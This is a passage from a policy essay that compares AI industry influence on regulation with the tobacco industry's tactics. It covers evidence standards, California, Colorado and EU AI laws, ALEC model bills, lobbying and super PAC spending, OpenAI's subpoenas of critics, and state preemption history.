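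Process rules would also change what companies write down. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to record dangers in emails, because an opposing lawyer may later show those emails to a jury. If every developer has to document its risks, careful developers are at less of a disadvantage when they investigate their own.

Such rules have costs, which Casper and colleagues discuss only briefly. They note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do some of the most demanding things on the list, but that does little to help a smaller company that has not. They also consider the fear that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones, and reply that if this happens, it will be because the information persuaded lawmakers. This is a good answer, but it also explains why a company might fight a reporting rule that it could easily afford.

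S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who broke with the company, called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, because medicines regulators demand proof before a company may sell a drug, and this protects patients because the company has to supply the proof. The same demand favours an industry when the public has to supply the proof and the industry holds the data.

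### Three similar statements

Casper and colleagues illustrate the tobacco parallel by printing three statements with the topic removed and asking readers which one was about AI. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer, one of the sceptics in *Merchants of Doubt*, called climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". In 2024 Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that current evidence did not justify the precautions in SB 1047, a state bill on the risks of the largest AI models.

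The statements sound alike, but whether each was reasonable depends on the missing subject. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1990 most climate scientists expected warming but could not yet clearly separate it from natural variation. By 2024 no AI model had caused mass casualties, the kind of disaster SB 1047 was mainly meant to prevent. So the doctor was asking for evidence that already existed, while Lofgren described the record more or less correctly. One could accept her description and still think California should act before a disaster.

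Motive is even harder to infer from the wording. Honest and paid sceptics both say that the evidence is too weak, so the claim barely helps to tell them apart. Lofgren represents part of Silicon Valley and might have wanted to protect local employers, or might simply have thought the bill was bad. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against drawing conclusions from quotations out of context.

They also quote Martin Casado, who has a clearer financial interest as a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. Casado wrote in December 2024 that governments should keep to existing regulation until they understand AI's marginal risks, meaning the danger it adds to that of older technology such as search engines. Measuring marginal risk is sensible, and many academics with no such investments recommend it. But in the passage they quote, Casado does not say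 how much added risk would be enough to justify new regulation, or who should have to measure it.

### The case for a higher standard

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) called for a high standard of evidence before lawmakers adopt "highly committal policy". They feared that a major law might do more harm than good if its drafters did not understand the risk. The proposal left out the company ties of five authors, an omission that Casper and colleagues consider a red flag.

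The text is less favourable to industry than that omission might suggest. Bommasani's group applied the high standard only to highly committal policy. They supported transparency requirements for advanced models, suggested that a registry might help, and wanted a system for reporting misuse and its consequences. Casper and colleagues would call all of these process rules, so the two groups disagree mostly about timing. Bommasani's group wanted more research first on which models such rules should cover and how much developers should disclose. Casper's group would legislate now, and complains that the proposal's milestones, such as "a taxonomy of risk vectors", are so vague that existing work arguably meets them. Casper's group is right about this, because anyone who wants delay can use a research programme with no clear end, whatever its proposers intended.

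The best idea in the proposal by Bommasani and colleagues is for researchers and policymakers to draw up a blueprint that matches possible findings, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, likens this to the "if-then commitments" in which developers promise particular safeguards if a model gains particular capabilities. The blueprint would make stalling harder, because a company that had accepted it could not easily ask for still more evidence once an agreed finding was made.

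Two of the five authors whose company ties were left out, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, went on to work on the 2025 California report, Li as one of its leaders. In that report, Bommasani and colleagues recommended public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and outside testing. Anyone trying to protect AI companies from scrutiny would be unlikely to recommend these measures. They also took a broad view of evidence that includes modelling and historical comparison, noting that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm.

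Arvind Narayanan, who also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, makes a more technical argument with Sayash Kapoor, a fellow Princeton researcher, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024). They ask what could justify a numerical estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Insurers estimate accident risk from past accidents, but no past event is much like extinction by AI. Scientists can estimate the danger from asteroids by combining physics with observations of small impacts, but no comparable theory covers AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among people with strong forecasting records.

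Forecasters' track records on other questions don't show whom to believe. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never gives a probability below 1 percent. The second forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But under a standard scoring rule, a floor of ε lowers the average score by only about ε², so it takes roughly 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or about a hundred million for a 1 percent floor, to distinguish the gap from luck.

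Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of such numbers, and should instead choose policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible.

This is convincing as a warning against false precision, but it is a weaker argument for leaving AI unrestricted, because nobody can show that a risk is small if nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, and that claim needs evidence too. They answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit other people's freedom. That principle is reasonable when applied to a ban on releasing open models, but it is a much weaker objection to a duty to report test results. Policymakers also have ways to handle uncertainty that don't rely on a made-up probability, as Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom)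 for AI Risk*.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in itself, but they do not ask governments to wait. They also call for resilience, which means strengthening society's defences instead of relying on control of the technology. A later essay from the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, warns that governments that neglect resilience now may be forced into harsher and less effective measures later.

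Others worry more about who writes the law than about weak evidence. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that legislators who hurry to regulate a technology they don't understand must depend on the largest companies for advice. Dickinson's example is California's 2018 privacy law, which lawmakers rushed through to head off a stricter ballot initiative funded by a property developer. They relied partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders. Large companies could absorb the cost of complying more easily than small ones. Dickinson would mostly leave new technology to general law, such as the law of fraud and negligence, which courts can adapt case by case.

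The rush to legislate in 2018 clearly gave the lobbyists an opportunity, but delay gives them one too, and more time to use it. Dickinson also concedes that the privacy law expanded users' rights, which they would not have gained if the legislature had waited. General law also has a discouraging record on tobacco, since American smokers sued for about forty years before cigarette makers paid them any damages.

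### What companies cite when regulators ask

American agencies regularly invite the public to comment on a planned rule or to send information before they draft one. Companies that want evidence to guide policy could be expected to send plenty of it, and scholars have worried that companies send too much. The law professor Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for cases in which well-funded companies gain control of a rule by overwhelming the agency with technical material that few others can produce or answer.

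Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for signs of this in AI policy in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026). They collected comments from 40 dockets, the public files that agencies keep on each proposed rule or request for information, and kept 2,664 after dropping very short comments and mass mailings. They used a language model to extract every source the commenters cited and checked its output against comments they had annotated by hand. They then compared types of commenter, holding comment length constant.

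A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Universities cited 2.4 times as many and civil society groups 2.3 times as many, or more than nine each. Trade associations and other coalitions cited 1.7 times as many as businesses. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites.

These results count against the idea that companies flood regulators with technical evidence, at least in public comments. Businesses submitted more comments than any other type of commenter, but they cited fewer research works (748) than universities (1,146) or civil society groups (1,302) in total, not just per page.

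Businesses also did not stand out for citing themselves. About half of their comments cited something by their own organisation, a rate that did not differ reliably from other groups'. In Tran and colleagues' figures, 16 percent of the research works that businesses cited were their own, compared with 40 percent for universities. These figures contradict the paper's statement that businesses refer to their own research most often. Thirty-eight organisations made more than half of all self-citations, and only ten of them were businesses.

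An earlier study that Tran and colleagues discuss offers a closer parallel with tobacco. It found that opponents of federal tobacco rules relied more than supporters on sources that had not passed peer review or had conflicts of interest. In the AI comments, about 42 percent of the cited research had not yet passed peer review, and this share did not differ reliably between types of commenter.

However, a citation count is a rough measure of technical information. A developer can fill pages with claims about its own systems without citing anything, and regulators may have no way to check them. The websites that businesses cited could be news stories or detailed company reports. Tran and colleagues also left out supplementary attachments, which would be an obvious way to overwhelm a regulator with material, although only 165 submissions had more than one attachment. They could not test whether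 the comments changed any rule, because many of the dockets have not led to one.

The paper argues that citing so little evidence "conflicts deeply" with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, and it describes those calls as a possible delaying tactic. That would be a fair criticism of a company that called for more evidence while citing little. But the paper does not record which commenters wanted delay, so it cannot show that the companies asking for more evidence were the ones supplying the least. Companies can also reach officials through private meetings and lobbying, where their citations are not counted.

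### Who asked for the delays

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors from 2026. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm, and let the state sue them if a model caused such harm. It combined what Casper and colleagues call process rules and substantive rules.

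OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI mainly argued that the federal government should set such rules, not that the danger was unproven. Anthropic, after winning amendments, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, supported it. AI developers were divided over the bill, whereas the largest tobacco companies had agreed on a limit to their concessions.

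Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He said California's approach must be "based on empirical evidence and science", and objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, so it might miss dangerous smaller ones. But he also said the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He commissioned the California report that month.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, release a report with each new model in the most capable class, and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers, but it omits SB 1047's compulsory audits, shutdown requirement and ban on unreasonably risky releases. California therefore got mostly process rules, about a year later than if Newsom had signed SB 1047. A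 reporting duty might have mattered during that year, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a key safety report.

The evidence also improved while California waited. According to Bommasani and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test, and in May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction. Supporters of the veto can fairly say that lawmakers knew more in 2025 than in 2024. But much of what they learned came from developers that chose to publish it, and Casper and colleagues argue that lawmakers should not have to rely on that choice.

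In Colorado the dispute was mainly about cost. In May 2024 the state passed a law, due to start on 1 February 2026, requiring AI developers, and businesses that use AI for decisions about jobs, loans or housing, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations. He later asked for more time, as did technology companies and local employers, who complained of expense and unclear duties. In August 2025, after talks broke down over whether developers or their customers should be liable, legislators moved the start date to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced the law with a narrower one, which starts on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and mainly requires that people be told when an automated system has influenced a decision about them and be able to challenge it.

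The number of businesses affected probably explains the different fates of Colorado's and California's AI laws better than the strength of the evidence does. Colorado's law addressed bias, one of the AI harms with established evidence, but it never took effect in its original form. California's SB 53 deals largely with catastrophes that have not happened, yet it took effect on time. SB 53 applies to a handful of very large developers, most of which were already publishing something similar to what it requires, while Colorado's law would have reached employers, banks and landlords across the state.

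The European Union postponed its rules for similar reasons. Under the AI Act of 2024, the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. They said the rules were unclear and threatened Europe's competitiveness. The complaint about clarity was reasonable, because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. The European Commission proposed a delay that November, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates. Most high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as toys and lifts, has until 2 August 2028.

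The companies' letter was coordinated but public, and its signatories did not need to deny that AI could do harm. They did not get everything they asked for. They had also wanted a pause in the rules for general-purpose models, but those rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2026.

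## Trade associations, think tanks, model bills and campaign money

The European executives who asked for a pause in the AI Act signed their own names. American companies often try to influence policy through trade associations, think tanks and political committees instead, as the cigarette makers did.

Companies lobby through trade associations partly to share the cost. A weaker law helps every firm in an industry, including those that did nothing to get it, so each firm would rather its rivals paid for the lobbying. A trade association addresses this by charging all its members dues. It also lets a company oppose a popular law without upsetting its customers, few of whom know which associations it belongs to.

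Intermediaries can also make one interest sound like many, since a legislator who hears the same objection from a trade association, a taxpayers' group and a think tank may take it for three separate opinions. In 1993 Philip Morris paid the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller to set up the National Smokers Alliance, which presented itself as a movement of ordinary smokers. Build American AI is a nonprofit that belongs to the AI industry's largest super PAC network and doesn't have to name its donors. It runs a "grassroots" campaign against stricter AI rules, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*.

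Trade associations promote some laws as well as trying to block others. *Nebraska's LB 525 As A Model for AI Chatbot Legislation* (Wham, 2026) recommends a chatbot law to other states. It appeared on a policy site run by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta. The recommendation doesn't show that the law is weak, but the association is unlikely to promote a law that its members find unacceptable.

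AI developers also have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its structure somewhat resembles that of the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, since rival companies pay for shared work on the risks of their products. But the tobacco committee mostly funded research that avoided the link between smoking and cancer, while the Forum publishes guidance on testing models for dangerous abilities.

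### How a model bill becomes law

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), founded in 1973, supplies model bills to lawmakers in all 50 states. Its members include state legislators, companies and advocacy groups. Ready-made text helps legislators with few staff and little time. Montana's legislature, for example, normally meets for at most 90 days every two years. In 2019 *USA Today*, *The Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity found that over eight years state lawmakers had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied largely from model texts by ALEC and other suppliers, and that more than 2,100 had become law.

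Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing Bias* (2025) describes how an AI bill passed through ALEC. The alliance, an advocacy group, drafted the bill to stop states from taxing AI less favourably than other things. Legislators and private members voted to adopt it at ALEC's annual meeting that July, and any ALEC legislator could then introduce it in their own state. Voters who later read the bill in a state legislature cannot easily tell who wrote it.

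ALEC used the same method on energy. In 2012 it adopted the Electricity Freedom Act, a model bill to repeal state requirements for utilities to buy renewable power. The Heartland Institute, a think tank that had taken money from Philip Morris in the 1990s, helped write the bill. Legislators in more than a dozen states tried to repeal or weaken such requirements the next year, mostly without success.

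The *Right to Compute Act*, ALEC's main AI text, treats owning and using computers, software and machine learning as part of the constitutional rights to property and free expression. A state or local government could restrict lawful use only where this was "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The bill lists some qualifying interests, including preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, and stopping nuisances from data centres.

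This is a very demanding test. American courts normally uphold an economic regulation if it has a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, and they reserve the "compelling interest" test for laws that restrict fundamental rights. Americans for Prosperity's *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026), which supports the bill, makes it sound much milder than it is by saying that the government would have to prove "a legitimate interest" in regulating computation.

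In 2025, Montana became the first state to enact a version. The preamble of Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025) matches ALEC's almost word for word, but the match alone doesn't show who copied whom. State Policy Network, which links state-level conservative think tanks, gives much of the credit to a local group, the Frontier Institute. Montana's law also requires a risk management policy for critical infrastructure that an AI system controls, whereas ALEC's bill only lists such a requirement among those a government may impose.

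Lawmakers in other states have taken up the idea. In New Hampshire, ALEC's lobbying affiliate, ALEC Action, backed a bill based on the model. Its *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* praises the bill for moving the burden of proof from citizens to the government, which would have to focus on "tangible, evidence-based threats". The bill would thus write into law the high standard of evidence that Casper and colleagues consider self-defeating. A city might have to prove a harm with data that only the developer has.

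The Act would probably constrain cities, counties and state agencies more than legislatures. Because it would be an ordinary statute, a later legislature could still pass a stricter law and declare that it meets the Act's test. But ALEC's definition of a government action includes local ordinances and permits, which are the main tools residents use against data centres. *Right-Wing Bill Mill Meeting Centers Voter Suppression, Protecting Data Centers* (Armiak, 2026) reports that ALEC took up data centres directly at its July 2026 meeting.

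However, the Right to Compute Act does not deny that AI can do harm. Its preamble says technology leaders themselves fear that some uses of powerful computing may pose a high risk to public health and safety. No public document appears to show that a leading AI developer wrote or paid for the act. Microsoft, Google and Facebook moved to leave ALEC in 2014, and Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, accused the group of "literally lying" about climate change.

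### Old organisations, new subject

Several organisations that now work on AI policy have a documented history with older industries. In 2011 ALEC's corporate board included representatives of ExxonMobil and the tobacco companies Altria and Reynolds American. Americans for Prosperity grew out of Citizens for a Sound Economy, which the industrialists Charles and David Koch helped to found. In 2013 Amanda Fallin, Rachel Grana and Stanton Glantz used the tobacco industry's own files to show that cigarette makers had given Citizens for a Sound Economy at least $5.3 million between 1991 and 2002. CCIA's record is on platform regulation, and in 2021 it and another trade group, NetChoice, sued Florida and Texas over laws on how social networks moderate posts.

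These links show continuity of organisation but do not establish a shared plan. Americans for Prosperity opposes most kinds of regulation and would probably oppose AI rules even without support from AI companies. Showing that AI companies direct it would require evidence like the tobacco files, such as a grant agreement that specifies the message or a draft bill with a company's edits.

The same caution applies to groups that want stricter rules. Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has paid for policy fellows in Washington and for much research on AI risk. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Critics have treated this as evidence that the research serves Anthropic, but Open Philanthropy had been funding work on AI risk for years before Anthropic existed.

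The AI industry's best-documented borrowing of a method is from the cryptocurrency industry. Molly White's newsletter, Citation Needed, reports that Leading the Future, the network that includes Build American AI, is explicitly modelled on the crypto industry's Fairshake super PAC and shares a strategist with it.

### Federal lobbying

Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, nearly 60 percent more than in the same months of 2025. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that, among larger firms, Meta and Alphabet raised their lobbying budgets in 2025, while Amazon and Microsoft spent slightly less than the year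 before. The larger firms' budgets also cover matters such as tax and competition law.

The totals also combine spending by companies that want opposite things. Anthropic, for example, asks for tighter export controls on advanced chips, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, has fought such controls. Not all of the lobbying money was spent against regulation, and an even smaller share of the election money was, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

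### Leading the Future and its rivals

Leading the Future, a super PAC network, began in August 2025. It wants light regulation and one national set of AI rules in place of state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. One arm, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports the network's claim that it and affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million by April. Citation Needed later counted $80.8 million for the super PACs. Money for groups that don't disclose their donors may explain part of the difference.

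Meta focused on state elections through two committees of its own, the American Technology Excellence Project and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. It put $65 million into them, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). Meta vice president Brian Rice told Quartz that a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" threatened American innovation.

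Public First, a network on the other side, supports stronger safeguards and also has one committee for each party. Its parent, Public First Action, doesn't have to name its donors, but Anthropic (2026) has disclosed giving it $40 million in two payments. Anthropic says that neither payment can go towards electing a candidate, but money for public education frees other money for elections. Individual employees faced no such limit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network's super PACs, and five colleagues together gave about $2.2 million more, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

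By June, Public First Action said it had raised $80 million, only $20 million of it from Anthropic as a company (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). The public doesn't know who gave most of the rest. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* rightly objects to this, since the group passes money to super PACs, which would have to name the donors if the money came from them directly.

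The super PAC Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

Its advertisements could also be hard to connect with AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), the investigative group Bellingcat examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement, while in Texas the same network promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". One advertisement for Gober came no closer to mentioning AI than a line about technology investment to "defeat China" (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Tobacco advertisers tried to persuade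 people that cigarettes might be safe, whereas these advertisements promote candidates the industry likes without disputing any harm from AI. Most viewers are unlikely to guess why the industry supports those candidates.

### What the money bought

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That figure excludes Meta's spending on state races. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) gives a total of $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from Leading the Future's side and $44.4 million from groups that want more regulation. Citation Needed puts Leading the Future's spending alone at $37.3 million, so the gap was probably smaller than Gage's figures suggest, but the industry clearly did not far outspend its opponents.

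The most expensive fight was over a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's law on advanced AI models, ran in the Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him and nothing against anyone else. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so even this success did not give the industry a clear ally.

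Bores's defeat may still have frightened other candidates. In an NPR interview before the primary, which appears in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White said that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law. White thought the super PACs mainly wanted to warn other politicians who might support stricter rules. That motive would explain why Leading the Future put so much of its budget into one primary. Any such effect is hard to test, because a legislator who drops a bill out of fear is unlikely to say so.

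The November results made that threat less credible. Leading the Future lost the three general election races that Gage classes as competitive. In the most expensive, it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Most of its other general election money went to candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains how the crypto industry uses this tactic to reward loyal politicians and raise its win rate. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

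Public First's results were better, but they are weak evidence of what its money achieved. The Democrats it backed won and nearly all of the Republicans it backed lost, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. In one Florida district the two networks backed opposing candidates, and the Democrat, backed by Leading the Future, won. A candidate's party seems to have mattered much more than which AI network backed them.

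Voters cared about data centres. They rejected the industry's position in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and 56 percent of respondents to an exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Other subjects scored higher, according to *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from a group that campaigns on AI risk. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI did not decide votes outside some local contests, but that strong federal legislation is now much more likely.

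Even before the vote, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI has demanded to know who funds its critics. In 2025, while defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its plan to become a more conventional company, it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. In August, a sheriff's deputy served one subpoena on Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the advocacy group Encode, at his home. Calvin said that OpenAI wanted private messages about SB 53, the California transparency bill that Encode was supporting. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a small watchdog, said that OpenAI had asked for records of everyone the group had spoken to about the restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices.

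OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company had reason to ask whether Musk was behind the groups, because several had opposed the restructuring soon after Musk sued. Encode had also filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. Calvin and Johnston both said Musk did not fund them.

The question about funding was legitimate, and journalists ask much the same one about Build American AI. But OpenAI's explanation doesn't account for the request about SB 53, which had little to do with Musk's claims. Answering a subpoena also costs a small nonprofit far more than sending one costs a large company. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

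The tobacco industry used subpoenas in a similar way. After Paul Fischer and colleagues found in 1991 that six-year-olds recognised the cartoon camel in R J Reynolds' advertising about as well as Mickey Mouse, the company demanded Fischer's research records, including the children's names. OpenAI did not seek scientific data, but in both cases a company's critics had to deal with its lawyers in a lawsuit to which they were not parties.

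### Companies on opposing sides

Leading the Future is the closest thing in AI politics to the organised effort that the third test requires. It has common funders, a stated purpose and a plan to continue. But the test concerns coordinated deception about harm, and someone can prefer national rules to state ones while accepting every known danger of AI. Even Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), which severely criticises AI companies' political spending, calls Leading the Future "an open effort" to elect helpful candidates.

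AI companies also disagree with one another, whereas the largest cigarette makers shared one position. OpenAI's president funds one network and Anthropic funds its main rival. Even some OpenAI staff gave money to the pro-safety side, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

A sceptic could reply that the two networks differ less than their advertising suggests. Both support some safeguards, particularly for children, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's official website, and both depend on people who have become rich from AI. Critics also suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would help its own business. If legislators heard only from these two networks, they might never consider a law that all the developers disliked, but in 2026 they also heard from other groups. One was Guardrails Alliance, which raised money from teachers' unions and AI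 workers and opposed industry-backed candidates.

Anthropic's proposals would also restrict Anthropic. It wants independent testing, civil penalties, and a way for governments to block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. The cigarette makers set up Operation Berkshire to stop any one of them from making concessions alone. Anthropic, by contrast, has already made concessions and is paying a group to persuade legislators to impose similar duties on its competitors.

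## Overriding state and local law, from tobacco to AI

Many of the companies paying for these campaigns want Congress to preempt state AI laws and replace them with one national set of rules. Tobacco companies sought preemption for decades, and their executives were unusually frank about why.

### Forms of preemption

*State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues, 2025) points out that a higher government can use preemption to guarantee everyone a minimum of protection, so preemption does not always weaken the law. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling sets a standard that they may not go beyond. Congress usually creates a ceiling with an express clause listing what states may not regulate. It can also pass such a clause without setting any standard of its own, in which case states lose their rules and no federal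 standard replaces them.

States can preempt city and county laws in all the same ways. Courts sometimes find preemption even without an express preemption clause, for instance when a company could not obey both the state and federal rules.

A strict national rule may protect people better than a dozen weak state laws, even if it forbids states from passing stricter ones, so nobody can judge a preemption bill without knowing what its federal standard requires.

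### One legislature or hundreds of councils

A company that wants to stop a rule has to send lobbyists everywhere the rule is proposed. In 1990 Walker Merryman of the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette makers' trade association, told the *Los Angeles Times* that the country had 95,000 local units of government and the industry had finite resources. SourceWatch's *Legislated smoking bans* quotes a similar complaint made in 1994 by David Laufer, a marketing director at Philip Morris, when 535 places in California were pursuing smoking bans.

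Local councils were also harder to win over. Victor Crawford, a former lobbyist for the Institute, said in 1995 that "we could never win at the local level", and that the industry therefore tried to move the subject to the federal government or, failing that, to the states. Crawford had turned against the industry by then, but serving executives wrote much the same. Tina Walls of Philip Morris wrote in 1994 that the company was "dead serious about achieving pre-emption in all 50 states". Both statements appear in *The Tobacco Industry on Why it Needs Preemption* (2017), a collection of 12 quotations from the campaign group Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights. The group chose the quotations, but half have archive numbers that let readers look up the originals.

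*The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012) reports that tobacco companies publicly argued, usually through third parties, that preemption would create a level playing field for businesses in different towns, let owners set their own smoking policies and protect restaurants and bars from losing trade. Internally, Ellen Merlo of Philip Morris warned in 1994 that people who could not smoke at work, in shops or in restaurants were "going to smoke less". The company was mainly protecting cigarette sales, though some restaurant owners probably did fear losing trade.

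Local rules also produce evidence. If one town bans smoking in restaurants and the restaurants stay open, the next town has less reason to believe that a ban will close them. Laufer conceded that the industry's economic arguments had lost credibility because its "dire predictions in the past rarely came true". Preemption prevents such trials, so an industry that obtains it and then asks for more evidence has made that evidence harder to get.

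### The warning label as a partial shield

The first important tobacco preemption was federal. In 1964, after the Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, the Federal Trade Commission announced a rule that would have required health warnings on cigarette packs and in advertisements. Some states were considering their own warnings. Congress then passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965, which required every pack to carry a mild warning that the industry accepted, "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The Act also protected the industry from stronger warnings by barring states and federal agencies from requiring any other health statement on packs or, until July 1969, any health statement at all in advertisements.

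When the temporary limit on advertising rules expired, Congress replaced it with a broader, permanent one that barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising of properly labelled cigarettes. In exchange, Congress strengthened the warning and banned cigarette advertisements on television and radio.

Congress had not said clearly whether a jury's award of damages counted as a state "requirement". The question reached the Supreme Court in 1992 in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*, the case about the New Jersey smoker Rose Cipollone. The Court held that the 1965 Act did not block damages claims. Under the controlling opinion, the later Act barred smokers from arguing that advertisements after 1969 should have carried more warnings, or that the advertising had neutralised the official warning. They could still sue over broken promises, deliberate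 lies, and conspiracy to hide the facts.

The label therefore protected the companies only partly, and not against claims over the conduct that later did them the most damage in court. It still helped them considerably, because a missing warning is much easier to prove than a lie. Cipollone's family dropped the case later in 1992, after nine years of litigation, because another trial would have cost too much. In 2001 the Court used the same clause to strike down Massachusetts' limits on outdoor cigarette advertising near schools. In 2009 Congress gave states back some of their power over the time, place and manner of such advertising, about 40 years after taking it away.

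### Weak state laws and strong local ones

From the mid-1980s the industry pursued the same aim in the states. A typical bill combined modest statewide smoking restrictions, full of exemptions, with a clause forbidding cities to pass stronger ones. Mowery and colleagues found that the industry's allies often introduced such a bill soon after a state's first local smoke-free rules appeared. In a 1995 speech reproduced in SourceWatch's *Preemptive legislation*, Steven Parrish of Philip Morris told colleagues that the company had "successfully passed preemptive legislation in 17 states" and was aiming for all 50.

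At the end of 2001, 18 states barred local smoking restrictions in government workplaces, private workplaces or restaurants, and 16 did so in all three. The laws had been in force for a median of 10.5 years. Delaware was the first to repeal its law, in 2002. Eight other states followed, though North Carolina repealed its law only for some settings, and by the end of 2011 the number of states with preemption had fallen to 12. Chakraborty and colleagues, who counted somewhat differently, found 11 states that preempted local workplace rules throughout 1999 to 2021.

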